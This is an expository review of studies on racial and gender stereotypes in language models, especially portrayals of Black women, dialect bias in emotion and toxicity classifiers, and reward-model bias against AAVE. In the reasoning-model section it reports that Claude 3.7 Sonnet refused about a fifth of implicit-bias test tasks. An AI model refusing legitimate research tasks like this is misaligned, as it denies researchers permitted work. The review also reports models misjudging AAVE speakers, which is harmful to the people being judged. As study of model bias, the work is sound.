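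Models' open-ended writing shows less sign of anger. In Cheng and colleagues' study, none of the words that distinguished GPT-3.5's descriptions of Black women were about temper. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* found that text models wrote in the dialect was more positive in sentiment than comparable text from human speakers, even where its content was stereotyped. But a cheerful tone doesn't rule out the Sapphire, a comic character since *Amos 'n' Andy*. A program that scores sentiment could easily rate a story about a sharp-tongued aunt as positive. Still, the questionnaire results alone are weak evidence that a model will write such a character without being asked to.

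### Anger read into a dialect

The evidence of racial bias about anger is stronger when models are used to assess what people have written. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "I be out every Friday" describes a habit, and "She a nurse" leaves out a verb that other dialects require. A model can learn to associate AAVE with Black people from its training text, so the dialect can signal race even when the writer doesn't mention it. An audit that only swaps "Black" for "White" in a prompt would not test this. The signal is imperfect, since many Black people don't use the dialect and some people of other races do.

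Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied programs that label the emotions in a text, which companies use in areas such as hiring and mental health. They took 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, used software to score each one for its density of AAVE features, and drew a sample of 875, about half with a high density.

Twelve people labelled the sample for seven emotions. Three of them were African American speakers of the dialect, and only their labels counted for the high-density tweets, while all twelve people's labels counted for the rest. This matters because an outsider may mistake a joke between friends for an insult, and a classifier that made the same mistake would then be scored as correct.

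The main measure was the false positive rate for anger, the share of tweets without anger, according to the labels, that a program nevertheless marked as angry:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\text{non-angry tweets marked angry}}{\text{all non-angry tweets}}$$

SpanEmo, a widely used classifier, had an error rate for anger of 25 per cent on tweets with little or no AAVE and 60 per cent on tweets with a lot of it. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer errors overall, about 12 per cent, but its error rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on AAVE tweets. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on more diverse writing, did only slightly better on anger, with a ratio of 2.6.

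The speakers of the dialect found more anger in the tweets than the other labellers did, yet the programs detected anger that even these speakers did not see. The exact rates deserve some caution. The researchers counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion whenever its score reached 0.05, a very low threshold that probably produced many false alarms in both groups. Also, about a quarter of the high-density tweets had only one labeller, and the rest had two.

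Two of the features that counted towards AAVE density involve profanity, including a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. The programs' labels depended more on these features than the AAVE speakers' labels did. Profanity may therefore explain some of the false anger labels, and that error would affect anyone who swears.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided most of this problem by writing 20 short messages in both standard American English and AAVE, keeping the content the same and changing mostly the grammar. Between January and March 2026, 19 models labeled whether each message expressed anger. All 19, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the AAVE versions as angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for nine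 of the models, even with only 20 pairs of messages.

Names had a much weaker effect. In a separate experiment, Törnberg inserted Black or White first names into otherwise identical short biographies. Eighteen of the 19 models rated the people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's gap was significant. The experiment compared Black and White names within each gender, so the data could show whether the gap is larger for Black women, but the published results combine women and men.

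Dorn and colleagues also compared the programs' labels with census figures. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents tended to have more tweets labelled as angry, with a median correlation of 0.27 across the programs. This can't show how many labels were wrong, because nobody checked the tweets by hand and moods may really differ between neighbourhoods. But anyone who used such a program to map a city's mood would risk mistaking dialect for anger.

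### Who means harm by a joke

One result points the other way. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave models a joke, said who was telling it to whom, and asked whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. They then swapped the speaker and the listener. A malicious verdict counts as +1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1. The bias score is the average difference over all the jokes *H*:

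$$B_{\text{diff}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\big[V(A\to B)-V(B\to A)\big]$$

Here *V* is the verdict, and the arrow points from speaker to listener. If a model labeled 40 of 100 jokes malicious when A told them and 20 when B did, and labeled all the others benign, the score would be 0.4.

Most of the study varied one characteristic at a time, but a small exploratory experiment combined race with sex. It used 100 jokes that mentioned no social group and two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. The table gives the pairs that include a Black woman. A positive score means the model found more malice when the first person in the pair told the joke.

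| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White man and Black woman | 0.45 (p = 0.002) | 0.09 (p = 0.414) |
| White woman and Black woman | 0.32 (p = 0.036) | 0.11 (p = 0.598) |
| Black man and Black woman | 0.01 (p = 0.781) | 0.07 (p = 0.412) |

Claude attributed less malice to Black women's jokes than to White speakers' jokes, and GPT-4o showed no reliable difference. If the models had applied the Sapphire stereotype, they should have attributed more malice to Black women's jokes. The result for White women is uncertain because a p-value of 0.036 would not be significant after correction for the 12 pairs the researchers tested.

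The scores also can't separate the effect of the speaker's identity from the effect of the listener's. Claude may respond favorably to Black women who tell jokes, or unfavorably to White people who joke at a Black woman's expense. The second reading fits the rest of the study, in which models were also much more likely to write jokes by Black speakers about White people than jokes by White speakers about Black people. A model could have learned to avoid jokes that target Black women and still portray them as bad-tempered.

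### How far the findings agree

The evidence is most consistent for dialect. Two studies by different researchers, one using real tweets and the other matched messages, found that models attributed more anger to AAVE. When a prompt states a person's race or implies it with a name, the results range from a large gap in Ministral to a reversal in Claude's judgements of jokes.

Developers may have worked harder on the signals that are easy to check. Törnberg found a similar split in hiring judgements. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average, but rated writers of AAVE as less hireable, by about 30 points. It is easy to notice when a model scores Lakisha below Emily, but few people would think to test the same cover letter in another dialect.

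The evidence that models reproduce the Sapphire stereotype is weaker than the evidence that they associate Black people in general with anger. The dialect studies did not separate women from men. The companion audit did, but two of its three models raised the aggression scores of Black men as well. None of these researchers counted how often the Black women in a model's stories shout, scold or humiliate a useless husband, the behaviour most people would recognise as the Sapphire's.

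## Why toxicity checks pass flattering stereotypes

Developers and researchers often check whether a model writes abusive text by running its output through a toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how rude or hateful a text is. The classifier may well flag a passage about a Sapphire who screams insults at her husband, but it will almost certainly pass one about a Black woman who never gives up. A model can therefore get a very low toxicity score even if it describes nearly every Black woman the same way.

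### From labelled comments to a score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, and another 29 used it to filter training text.

According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and attacks on someone's identity.

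To build a classifier like this, developers pay people to label comments as toxic or harmless, then train a program to predict the labels. Perspective uses a neural network, but a simpler classifier shows the principle:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the text contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is the word's learned weight, and *b* is a starting value. The formula turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose *b* is −3, "useless" has a weight of 2 and "fool" has a weight of 2.5. A sentence with both words has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, while one with no weighted words has a total of −3 and a score of 0.05. Since people rarely label a comment toxic for containing "strong" or "resilient", such words will get weights near zero or below it.

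The user then picks a threshold and treats everything above it as toxic. Many researchers have used 0.7, often without reporting it. Perspective's documentation, as a GitHub user quoted it, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real collection of text. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of readers would object.

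Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49 per cent fewer scored above the threshold. An auditor who compared a new language model's score with an old published one could mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement in the language model.

Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers users no help in moving to another service. Anyone planning an audit for 2027 will need a different tool, though Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will allow some comparisons.

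### Four figures, four sentences

The table applies this logic to one invented sentence for each of the four main figures. The outcomes are predicted from how such classifiers work, not measured.

| Figure | Sentence | What could raise the score | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Black Woman | "She buried a husband and raised four children, and nobody ever saw her cry." | Almost nothing | Passes |
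| Mammy | "Ruth loved the Carter children like her own and never once asked for a day off." | Nothing | Passes |
| Jezebel | "Keisha smiled at every man in the bar, and nobody expected her to go home alone." | A faint sexual suggestion | Probably passes |
| Sapphire | "'You useless fool,' Denise shouted, before he could open his mouth." | "Useless", "fool" | Probably flagged |

The Sapphire sentence fails because it contains an insult, and the insult is aimed at Denise's husband. The score would be the same if a White man had shouted it. Replacing the sentence with "In eleven years, Denise had never let him finish a sentence" would keep the stereotype, and the new sentence would probably pass. An explicit version of the Jezebel would fail for its sexual vocabulary, whoever it described.

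A reader has to know that the Carters are White, that Ruth is their Black servant, and that slaveholders told stories like this one to recognise the Mammy, and the sentence states none of this. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hateful text that takes background knowledge to understand, and a kindly stereotype is presumably even harder to detect.

Stating the women's race might raise the scores a little, but the increase would reflect the mention of race rather than the stereotype. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it named an identity. A classifier with this fault might flag the sentence about Ruth once it contained the word "Black", but it would be just as likely to flag a sentence about a Black woman who repairs clocks.

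### A pattern across many texts

The first sentence in the table is unobjectionable on its own. It becomes a stereotype only if a model tells this story more often about Black women than about other people. At its simplest, the number an auditor needs is

$$\Delta=P(\text{resilient}\mid\text{Black woman})-P(\text{resilient}\mid\text{White woman})$$

where each *P* is the share of a group's stories that present the heroine as resilient. If a model does this in 700 of 1,000 stories about Black women and 150 of 1,000 about White women, the difference is 55 percentage points. A toxicity classifier scores each of the 2,000 stories separately and passes them all, so both groups end up with a toxicity rate of zero. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the classifier would start to flag arguments and swearing long before it flagged perseverance.

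Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Most 150-word paragraphs are longer than that, so the end of a story had no effect on its score.

The word lists from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show how positive this kind of writing can be. Cheng and colleagues scored their personas with VADER, a program that looks up the positive or negative value of each word, adjusts for things like negation, and adds the values up. It then squeezes the total *x* onto a scale from −1 to 1:

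$$s=\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

The average sentiment score was 0.83 for GPT-4's personas and 0.93 for GPT-3.5's. None of the distinguishing words listed for the various groups had a negative score, so an auditor searching for hostile vocabulary would have found nothing to report.

These averages look more extreme than they are. A total of 6 gives a score of 0.84, and a total of 10 gives 0.93, so a few warm adjectives can bring a whole paragraph close to the maximum. The averages also cover all 15 combinations of race and gender, not only Black women. And VADER measures sentiment, not toxicity, and a cheerful text can contain a slur. The result is still good indirect evidence, because descriptions this positive contain very little that a toxicity classifier would flag.

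### When harmless dialect scores as toxic

The same classifiers also flag harmless text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite repeated findings that Perspective too often flags harmless text in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use. Other studies found that it labelled people's replies to hate speech as hateful. A Black woman's everyday post in AAVE could therefore score as more toxic than a chatbot's cliché about Black women's strength.

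Outsiders can measure this error but can't tell what caused it, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments. The labellers may have misjudged the dialect, their instructions may have misled them, or the comments may have included little harmless text in the dialect.

The error matters more when developers use a classifier to clean up training text. Google and DeepMind have both reported removing text that Perspective flagged. A filter with this bias deletes a disproportionate amount of AAVE, which was already scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect's share of the documents in major training datasets at between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent. If researchers then use Perspective to grade the finished model, they can't tell from the grade what the filter removed.

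This could make the stereotypes worse. The filter would remove some of what Black women write about themselves, including jokes, complaints and swearing, but keep other people's admiring articles about them in standard English. A model trained on what remained would have fewer examples of Black women being ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare their stories.

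### Why training might keep the praise

Cheng and colleagues suspected that raters who look for denigration let flattering stereotypes through. The mathematics of reward models suggests how this could happen. Developers fit the reward model, *r*, to raters' choices between two answers, *A* and *B*, so that

$$P(\text{raters prefer }A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose answer *A* describes a resilient Black woman and answer *B* describes a lazy one. If 99 per cent of raters prefer *A*, the reward model learns to score it about 4.6 points higher, and training pushes the main model strongly away from answers like *B*. If both answers instead describe resilient Black women and raters split evenly, the reward model learns to score them equally, and the comparison gives no training signal to change how often the main model describes Black women as resilient.

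The raters would also have to see answers about different groups together to notice the pattern. Someone who compares two descriptions of a Black woman doesn't see the description of a White woman who does yoga, because it answers a different prompt. If raters also like warm writing, training could make the praise more common than it was in the original text.

This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The closest test comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had such training. They measured which adjectives from a fixed list each model most associated with African Americans, and used people's ratings of the adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very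 positive). The average for the top adjectives rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. (The journal version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the reported test statistic only fits a negative number.)

The model with human feedback was far more complimentary, as the hypothesis predicts, but the two models also differed in other ways. RoBERTa and T5, two older models that had no human feedback, also produced mostly favourable adjectives, such as "passionate" and "artistic", so human feedback can't be the only source of the praise. Developers may, for example, have filtered out insults before training. The study did not ask about women separately, and neither "strong" nor "resilient" was among its top adjectives.

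### Overt and covert bias

The main purpose of Hofmann and colleagues' study was to compare what models say about a group when someone names it with how they judge its members when nobody does. They call the first kind of bias overt and the second covert. To measure covert bias, they gave 12 models tweets in AAVE and in standard English, inserted into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared how likely each model was to continue with a given adjective. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the score is

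$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{AAVE tweet }i)}{p(x\mid\text{standard tweet }i)}$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.04 after an AAVE tweet and 0.02 after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAVE. The study used 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning, as well as unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things.

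The table gives the five adjectives with the strongest association in three OpenAI models.

| Model | Race named (overt) | Dialect only (covert) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

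From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the overt adjectives changed from mostly insulting to entirely flattering, while the covert ones stayed hostile. The average favourability of the covert adjectives rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. An auditor who asked GPT-4 about African Americans in 2023 would have concluded that its associations with them were positive.

The covert associations also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of AAVE speakers and 62.1 per cent of standard English speakers. They chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of murderers who spoke AAVE and 22.8 per cent of those who spoke standard English. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

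Hofmann and colleagues think developers reduced overt bias because they knew to look for it, whereas the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat both dialects equally. These results are for models from 2023 and earlier, but Törnberg's 2026 tests of anger and hiring suggest newer models have a similar problem.

"Aggressive", "loud" and "rude" would all fit the Sapphire stereotype. But the study did not separate women from men, so it can't show that a model has a hostile stereotype of Black women beneath a flattering one.

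Reward models could carry a bias against AAVE into training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points when software translated the prompts and answers into AAVE, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. In one example, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's phone. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in AAVE it scored an answer that gave out a PIN higher.

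All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. On human-written text, nine favoured AAVE, six favoured standard English, and two showed no reliable difference. Clumsy translation may partly explain the lower scores for translated answers, since AAVE speakers rated one of the software's two translation methods only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also did not test for flattery. To check the rater hypothesis, someone could give a reward model two equally well-written descriptions of a Black woman, one about her resilience and the other about her tennis, then repeat the test with a White woman.

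Models that avoid biased statements often still show bias on psychologists' tests of implicit bias. In a word association test, for instance, a model might assign each pleasant or unpleasant word on a list to either Black or White names. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the result by adding the share of unpleasant words given to Black names to the share of pleasant words given to White names, then subtracting 1. Shares of 80 and 70 per cent give a score of 0.5, and an even split gives 0. As the paper's title indicates, letting a model reason before it answers reduces the bias, but only selectively.

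*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), an earlier version of a study published in November 2026, measured effort by counting the tokens in models' reasoning instead of examining their answers. Five reasoning models had to sort names by a rule that either matched a common association or reversed it, for example by putting African American names with pleasant words. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens on average when the rule reversed the association. On the three race tests, the difference was between 0.64 and 0.72 standard deviations.

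On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite and used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It often identified the task as a bias test, and it refused about a fifth of the time, mostly when the rule was stereotypical. By contrast, o3-mini refused mostly because the rule went against the stereotype. Safety training by different developers can evidently produce opposite reactions to the same task.

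Longer reasoning doesn't prove prejudice, however. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the measure picks up any familiar association. The race and gender tests were separate, and a result for Black women can't be inferred from them.

### What current tools and system cards cover

The tools that could replace Perspective mostly detect the same kinds of content. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories covering harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and none of them covers flattering stereotypes such as the devoted servant or the tireless grandmother.

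Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because the user writes the policy they apply. An auditor could describe the Mammy stereotype in the policy and have the tool flag any text that resembles it. This would find individual examples, including some with no rude words. But the results would depend heavily on how the auditor worded the policy, and because the tool would still classify each text separately, it could not show whether the stereotype was common or occasional.

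Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. One of Anthropic's cards lists two bias evaluations: a test of political bias and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that nobody can know.

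BBQ includes questions that combine race with gender, but a single overall score would mix them with questions about age, religion, disability and other characteristics, which could hide a problem specific to Black women. The questions are also multiple choice, so a model could answer them all correctly and still give every Black heroine a life of struggle when asked to write a story.

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, released in 2026, performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity", and says much the same about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Similar results are reassuring about stereotypes only if the earlier tests could detect them.

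OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on safety benchmarks that include difficult conversations drawn from real use. They mainly measure whether the model avoids responses that OpenAI's policies forbid. The card also reports a test on harmful requests that combine text and images, which includes a hate category. A flattering cliché about Black women would be unlikely to count as a failure in the benchmarks or this test, because it breaks no rule about forbidden content.

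### What the filters are for

Toxicity classifiers don't deserve all the blame for this. Jigsaw built Perspective to help publishers and moderators deal with abusive comments, and a newspaper that gets thousands of comments a day has good reason to care more about threats than about clichés. In tests on real hate speech, Perspective did poorly but still beat academic models. Its faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published some of them itself. Hartmann and colleagues caution that its closed competitors may be no better.

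A filter that blocked "strong" or "resilient" would do more harm than good. It would reject obituaries, references for nurses and birthday messages to mothers. If it applied only to text about Black women, it would stop people from praising them in words they could use about anyone else, and it would keep the many Black women who describe themselves as strong from saying so. A model trained to satisfy such a filter could write the same stories with "unwavering" instead.

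A toxicity score near zero shows that a model has avoided the kind of language that people had labelled as toxic. That is worth knowing before a company releases a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the model portrays people fairly. Hartmann and colleagues found researchers using Perspective's scores to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, often without explaining why a measure of rudeness was suitable for those questions.

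## Whether flattering portrayals do harm

The usual argument against flattering portrayals of Black women is that they create a harmful expectation of strength. According to this argument, language models call Black women strong and resilient more often than they do other people, and readers come to expect strength from the Black women they know, or from themselves. Black women would then hide their distress, and other people would offer them less help.

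Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The word counts for models from 2022 to 2025 support the claim about overuse fairly well, and health researchers have studied Black women who hold themselves to an ideal of strength. There is much less research on the step between the two, which is how the text affects people who read it.

### The Superwoman Schema

In 2010 Cheryl Woods-Giscombé drew on qualitative research with Black women to describe the Superwoman Schema, a set of beliefs about how a Black woman ought to behave. It overlaps heavily with the Strong Black Woman but divides the ideal into five parts. She and her colleagues later wrote a questionnaire of 35 statements, which a woman rates from 0 ("not true for me") to 3 ("true for me all the time"). The table shows how many statements belong to each part.

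| Part | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to present an image of strength | 6 | "I have to be strong" |
| Obligation to suppress emotions | 7 | "I keep my problems to myself to prevent burdening others" |
| Resistance to being vulnerable | 7 | "It's hard for me to accept help from others" |
| Intense motivation to succeed despite limited resources | 6 | "I accomplish my goals with limited resources" |
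| Obligation to help others | 9 | "I put everyone else's needs before mine" |

Dividing the ideal is useful because some parts go with worse health and others don't. In *Contextualizing Help-Seeking Attitudes and Help-Seeking Intention*, Nelson, Gebretensay and colleagues (2024) gave the questionnaire to 167 Black women at college, whose average age was 22. The students endorsed all five parts, with average scores between 64 and 78 per cent of the maximum. They also said how likely they were to see a mental health professional if they had a problem. Those who scored higher on suppressing emotions or resisting vulnerability were less willing to go (correlations of −0.26 and −0.27). The correlations for the other three parts were between −0.02 and −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

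A correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between students. Some of the correlation may also come from the wording, since a student who agrees that she finds it hard to accept help is likely to say she won't look for any. The correlation was weaker among students who thought well of professional help, which suggests the ideal matters most for women who already doubt professional help.

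### Older women and teenage girls

*Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression* (Erving, Frazier and Davidson-Turner, 2024) analysed answers from 1,217 Black women aged 50 and over to a national American survey in 2010 and 2012. The survey did not include the Superwoman questionnaire, so the study used substitutes. It measured strength and motivation to succeed by mastery, the feeling of being in control of one's life; suppressed emotions by four statements about keeping anger in; and the obligation to help others by how often the women said a spouse, children, relatives and friends made too many demands.

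The women reported an average of 1.8 out of eight depressive symptoms in the past week. The researchers put all the substitutes into one equation, along with age, education, income, employment and physical illness:

$$\text{symptoms}=\text{baseline}-0.18\times\text{mastery}+0.43\times\text{suppressed anger}+\text{other terms}$$

Mastery was scored from 1 to 6 and suppressed anger from 1 to 4. One standard deviation more mastery was associated with about 0.2 fewer symptoms, and one standard deviation more suppressed anger with about 0.3 more, so the two effects nearly cancel out for a woman who is high on both. Each extra point of suppressed anger was also associated with 1.45 times the odds of having three or more symptoms. For a woman with the average risk of 27 per cent, one extra point would mean a risk of about 35 per cent. Heavy demands from children were also associated with more symptoms,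 but demands from friends were not.

Mastery is a favorable proxy for the ideal of strength, because it reflects a woman's confidence that she can do anything she sets her mind to, whereas the ideal is a duty to be strong. Depression can also make people feel less in control, so the low mastery may result from the symptoms.

Among teenagers, the direction of the link seems to depend on age. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Superwoman schema and metabolic syndrome in Black adolescent girls*, studied 256 girls aged 14 to 19 from lower-income households in the Chicago area. The girls answered a 12-statement version of the questionnaire that left out resistance to vulnerability. The researchers measured signs of metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for diabetes, heart disease and stroke. Only 4 per cent of the girls met the criteria for it, so the researchers combined waist size,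 blood pressure, blood fats and blood sugar into a single risk score.

Across all the girls, the schema had no overall relation to the risk score. But the published coefficients imply that the effect of one extra point on the schema's four-point scale changes with age, roughly like this:

$$\text{change in risk score}\approx-0.02+0.09\times(\text{age}-16.5)$$

An extra point goes with a risk score about 0.25 lower at age 14 and about 0.2 higher at age 19. The standard deviation of the risk score was 0.54, so neither difference is trivial. Chen and colleagues suggest that striving and self-reliance help a girl at first and wear her down as her responsibilities grow. But they did not follow anyone over time, so the older girls may have differed from the younger ones in other ways. The result is also statistically borderline (p = 0.031), as are two similar findings about conflict between home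 and school (p = 0.058) and feeling in control (p = 0.050).

Chen and colleagues review earlier studies of adults, whose results are just as mixed. The obligations to show strength and to help others were linked to a higher risk of high blood pressure, but motivation to succeed was linked to a lower risk. Resistance to vulnerability, which looked unhelpful among the students, was linked to longer telomeres, the protective chromosome caps that tend to shorten with age.

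The studies of students, older women and teenagers are correlational, and each collected data from its participants only once. They can't show that the ideal causes ill health, since women under more strain may also have more need to be strong. If the ideal does cause harm, suppressed emotion is the most likely cause. This somewhat weakens the argument that the models' portrayals do harm, because the distinctive words that Cheng and colleagues found were about strength, not restraint. Readers can still learn restraint from a story, for example one in which the heroine is admired for never crying in front of her children.

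### When other people expect strength

The Superwoman questionnaire measures what a woman demands of herself. The argument about generated text is at least as much about what other people expect of her, such as when a manager gives a Black employee the extra shift, assuming she can handle it. None of the health studies measured other people's expectations.

Interviews give some idea of how flattering portrayals feel to Black women. Omowale, Mangum and colleagues (2024), in *Work as a social determinant of maternal health*, spoke to 17 college-educated Black mothers in 2019 about working during and after pregnancy. One had told her husband to stop calling her superwoman, because the word "negates all the human things that I experience" and could lead her to neglect them, but he kept saying it. He presumably meant it as praise, so her complaint closely resembles the one critics make about language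 models. This is one woman's account, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether it affects anyone's health.

### Whether readers absorb stereotypes

Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan reviewed the research on positive stereotypes in 2015 and argued that they can do harm partly because they seem harmless. In experiments that Kay and other colleagues published in 2013, people who read that African Americans were athletic were less sceptical of what they read than people who read a negative stereotype, and more inclined to think that racial differences were biological. However, the articles in those experiments presented the stereotype as a general truth, while a generated story only implies it.

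Several newer experiments use content from AI, mostly to study stereotypes of men and women. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose the character traits that fitted their first impressions of 24 faces, then did the same for 24 new faces with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In two of the experiments the advice was a pair of highlighted traits, and in the other two it was a short description that GPT-3.5 had written around three traits.

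Other people had already rated each trait from 1, strongly associated with women, to 5, strongly associated with men. The measure of bias was the difference between the average ratings of the traits that a participant chose for men and for women:

$$\text{bias}=\bar g_{\text{men}}-\bar g_{\text{women}}$$

If someone's choices averaged 3.4 for men and 2.8 for women without advice, the bias would be 0.6. If the bias rose to 1.0 with advice, the advice would have added 0.4. Stereotyped advice did increase the bias, whether given as bare traits or as GPT-3.5's descriptions. Advice that went against the stereotype removed and even reversed the bias, although people followed it less readily.

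Stereotypes of women as warm and caring are fairly flattering, so the experiment is relevant to the Strong Black Woman stereotype. But the participants chose traits immediately after getting the advice, and some may have gone along with it without believing it. The experiment also used only faces of young White adults, to keep racial stereotypes out of the results.

A biased assistant can also affect what people write. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used Llama-3.3-70B, and some used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. A classifier calculated the share of each plan's sentences that showed the person as independent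 or ambitious.

For students working alone, this share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men. With the biased assistant, the gap grew to 24 points because the students described the women as less ambitious. With the ordinary assistant, it was only 3 points, so a model that treats men and women alike may reduce the stereotypes in people's writing. However, there were only about 20 essays for each combination of assistant and gender, and the researchers had made the biased model much more biased than a normal one. The essays also show only what the students wrote while using a chatbot, which may not be what they came to believe.

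Evidence of a lasting effect is weaker. In three studies with a total of 1,881 people, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, showed participants AI-generated pictures of physicists, nurses and other workers, then used a reaction-time test to measure how strongly they associated men with brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association compared with neutral pictures, such as birds and books, perhaps because it was already strong. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened it, but fewer than 5 per cent of participants preferred them. If the same is true of the Strong Black Woman, another story about her would have little effect on readers who already know the stereotype, and a different kind of story might do some good.

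Text may also have less effect than pictures. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* describes a study in *Nature* in which stereotyped images left people with a stronger gender bias three days later, but biased text did not. But people can use a chatbot every day for years, which no short experiment can reproduce. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who worked with a biased AI became more biased when judging whether a group of faces looked happy or sad. That task did not involve race or gender, so the result shows only that people can pick up an AI's bias.

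The most relevant result for flattering stereotypes comes from *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025), a study of pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, they generated 1,110 images and ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to pick a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid those they considered harmful, but they did not avoid those they considered harmless. Someone choosing a picture or a paragraph for a company newsletter might well consider a portrayal of a resilient Black woman harmless and publish it.

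### The missing experiment

No study seems to have given readers generated text that portrays Black women as strong and then measured what they thought of real Black women. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) reviewed 91 studies, 62 of which discussed harm from the way AI represents people. Most of the papers anticipated bias and harm, which is different from measuring an effect on readers.

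In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated generated passages of African American English on scales that included how mocking and how offensive they were. The models' passages were roughly comparable to human writing on many of the linguistic measures. The study shows that researchers can recruit suitable readers, but it didn't test how those readers would respond to repeated stories about Black women who never give up.

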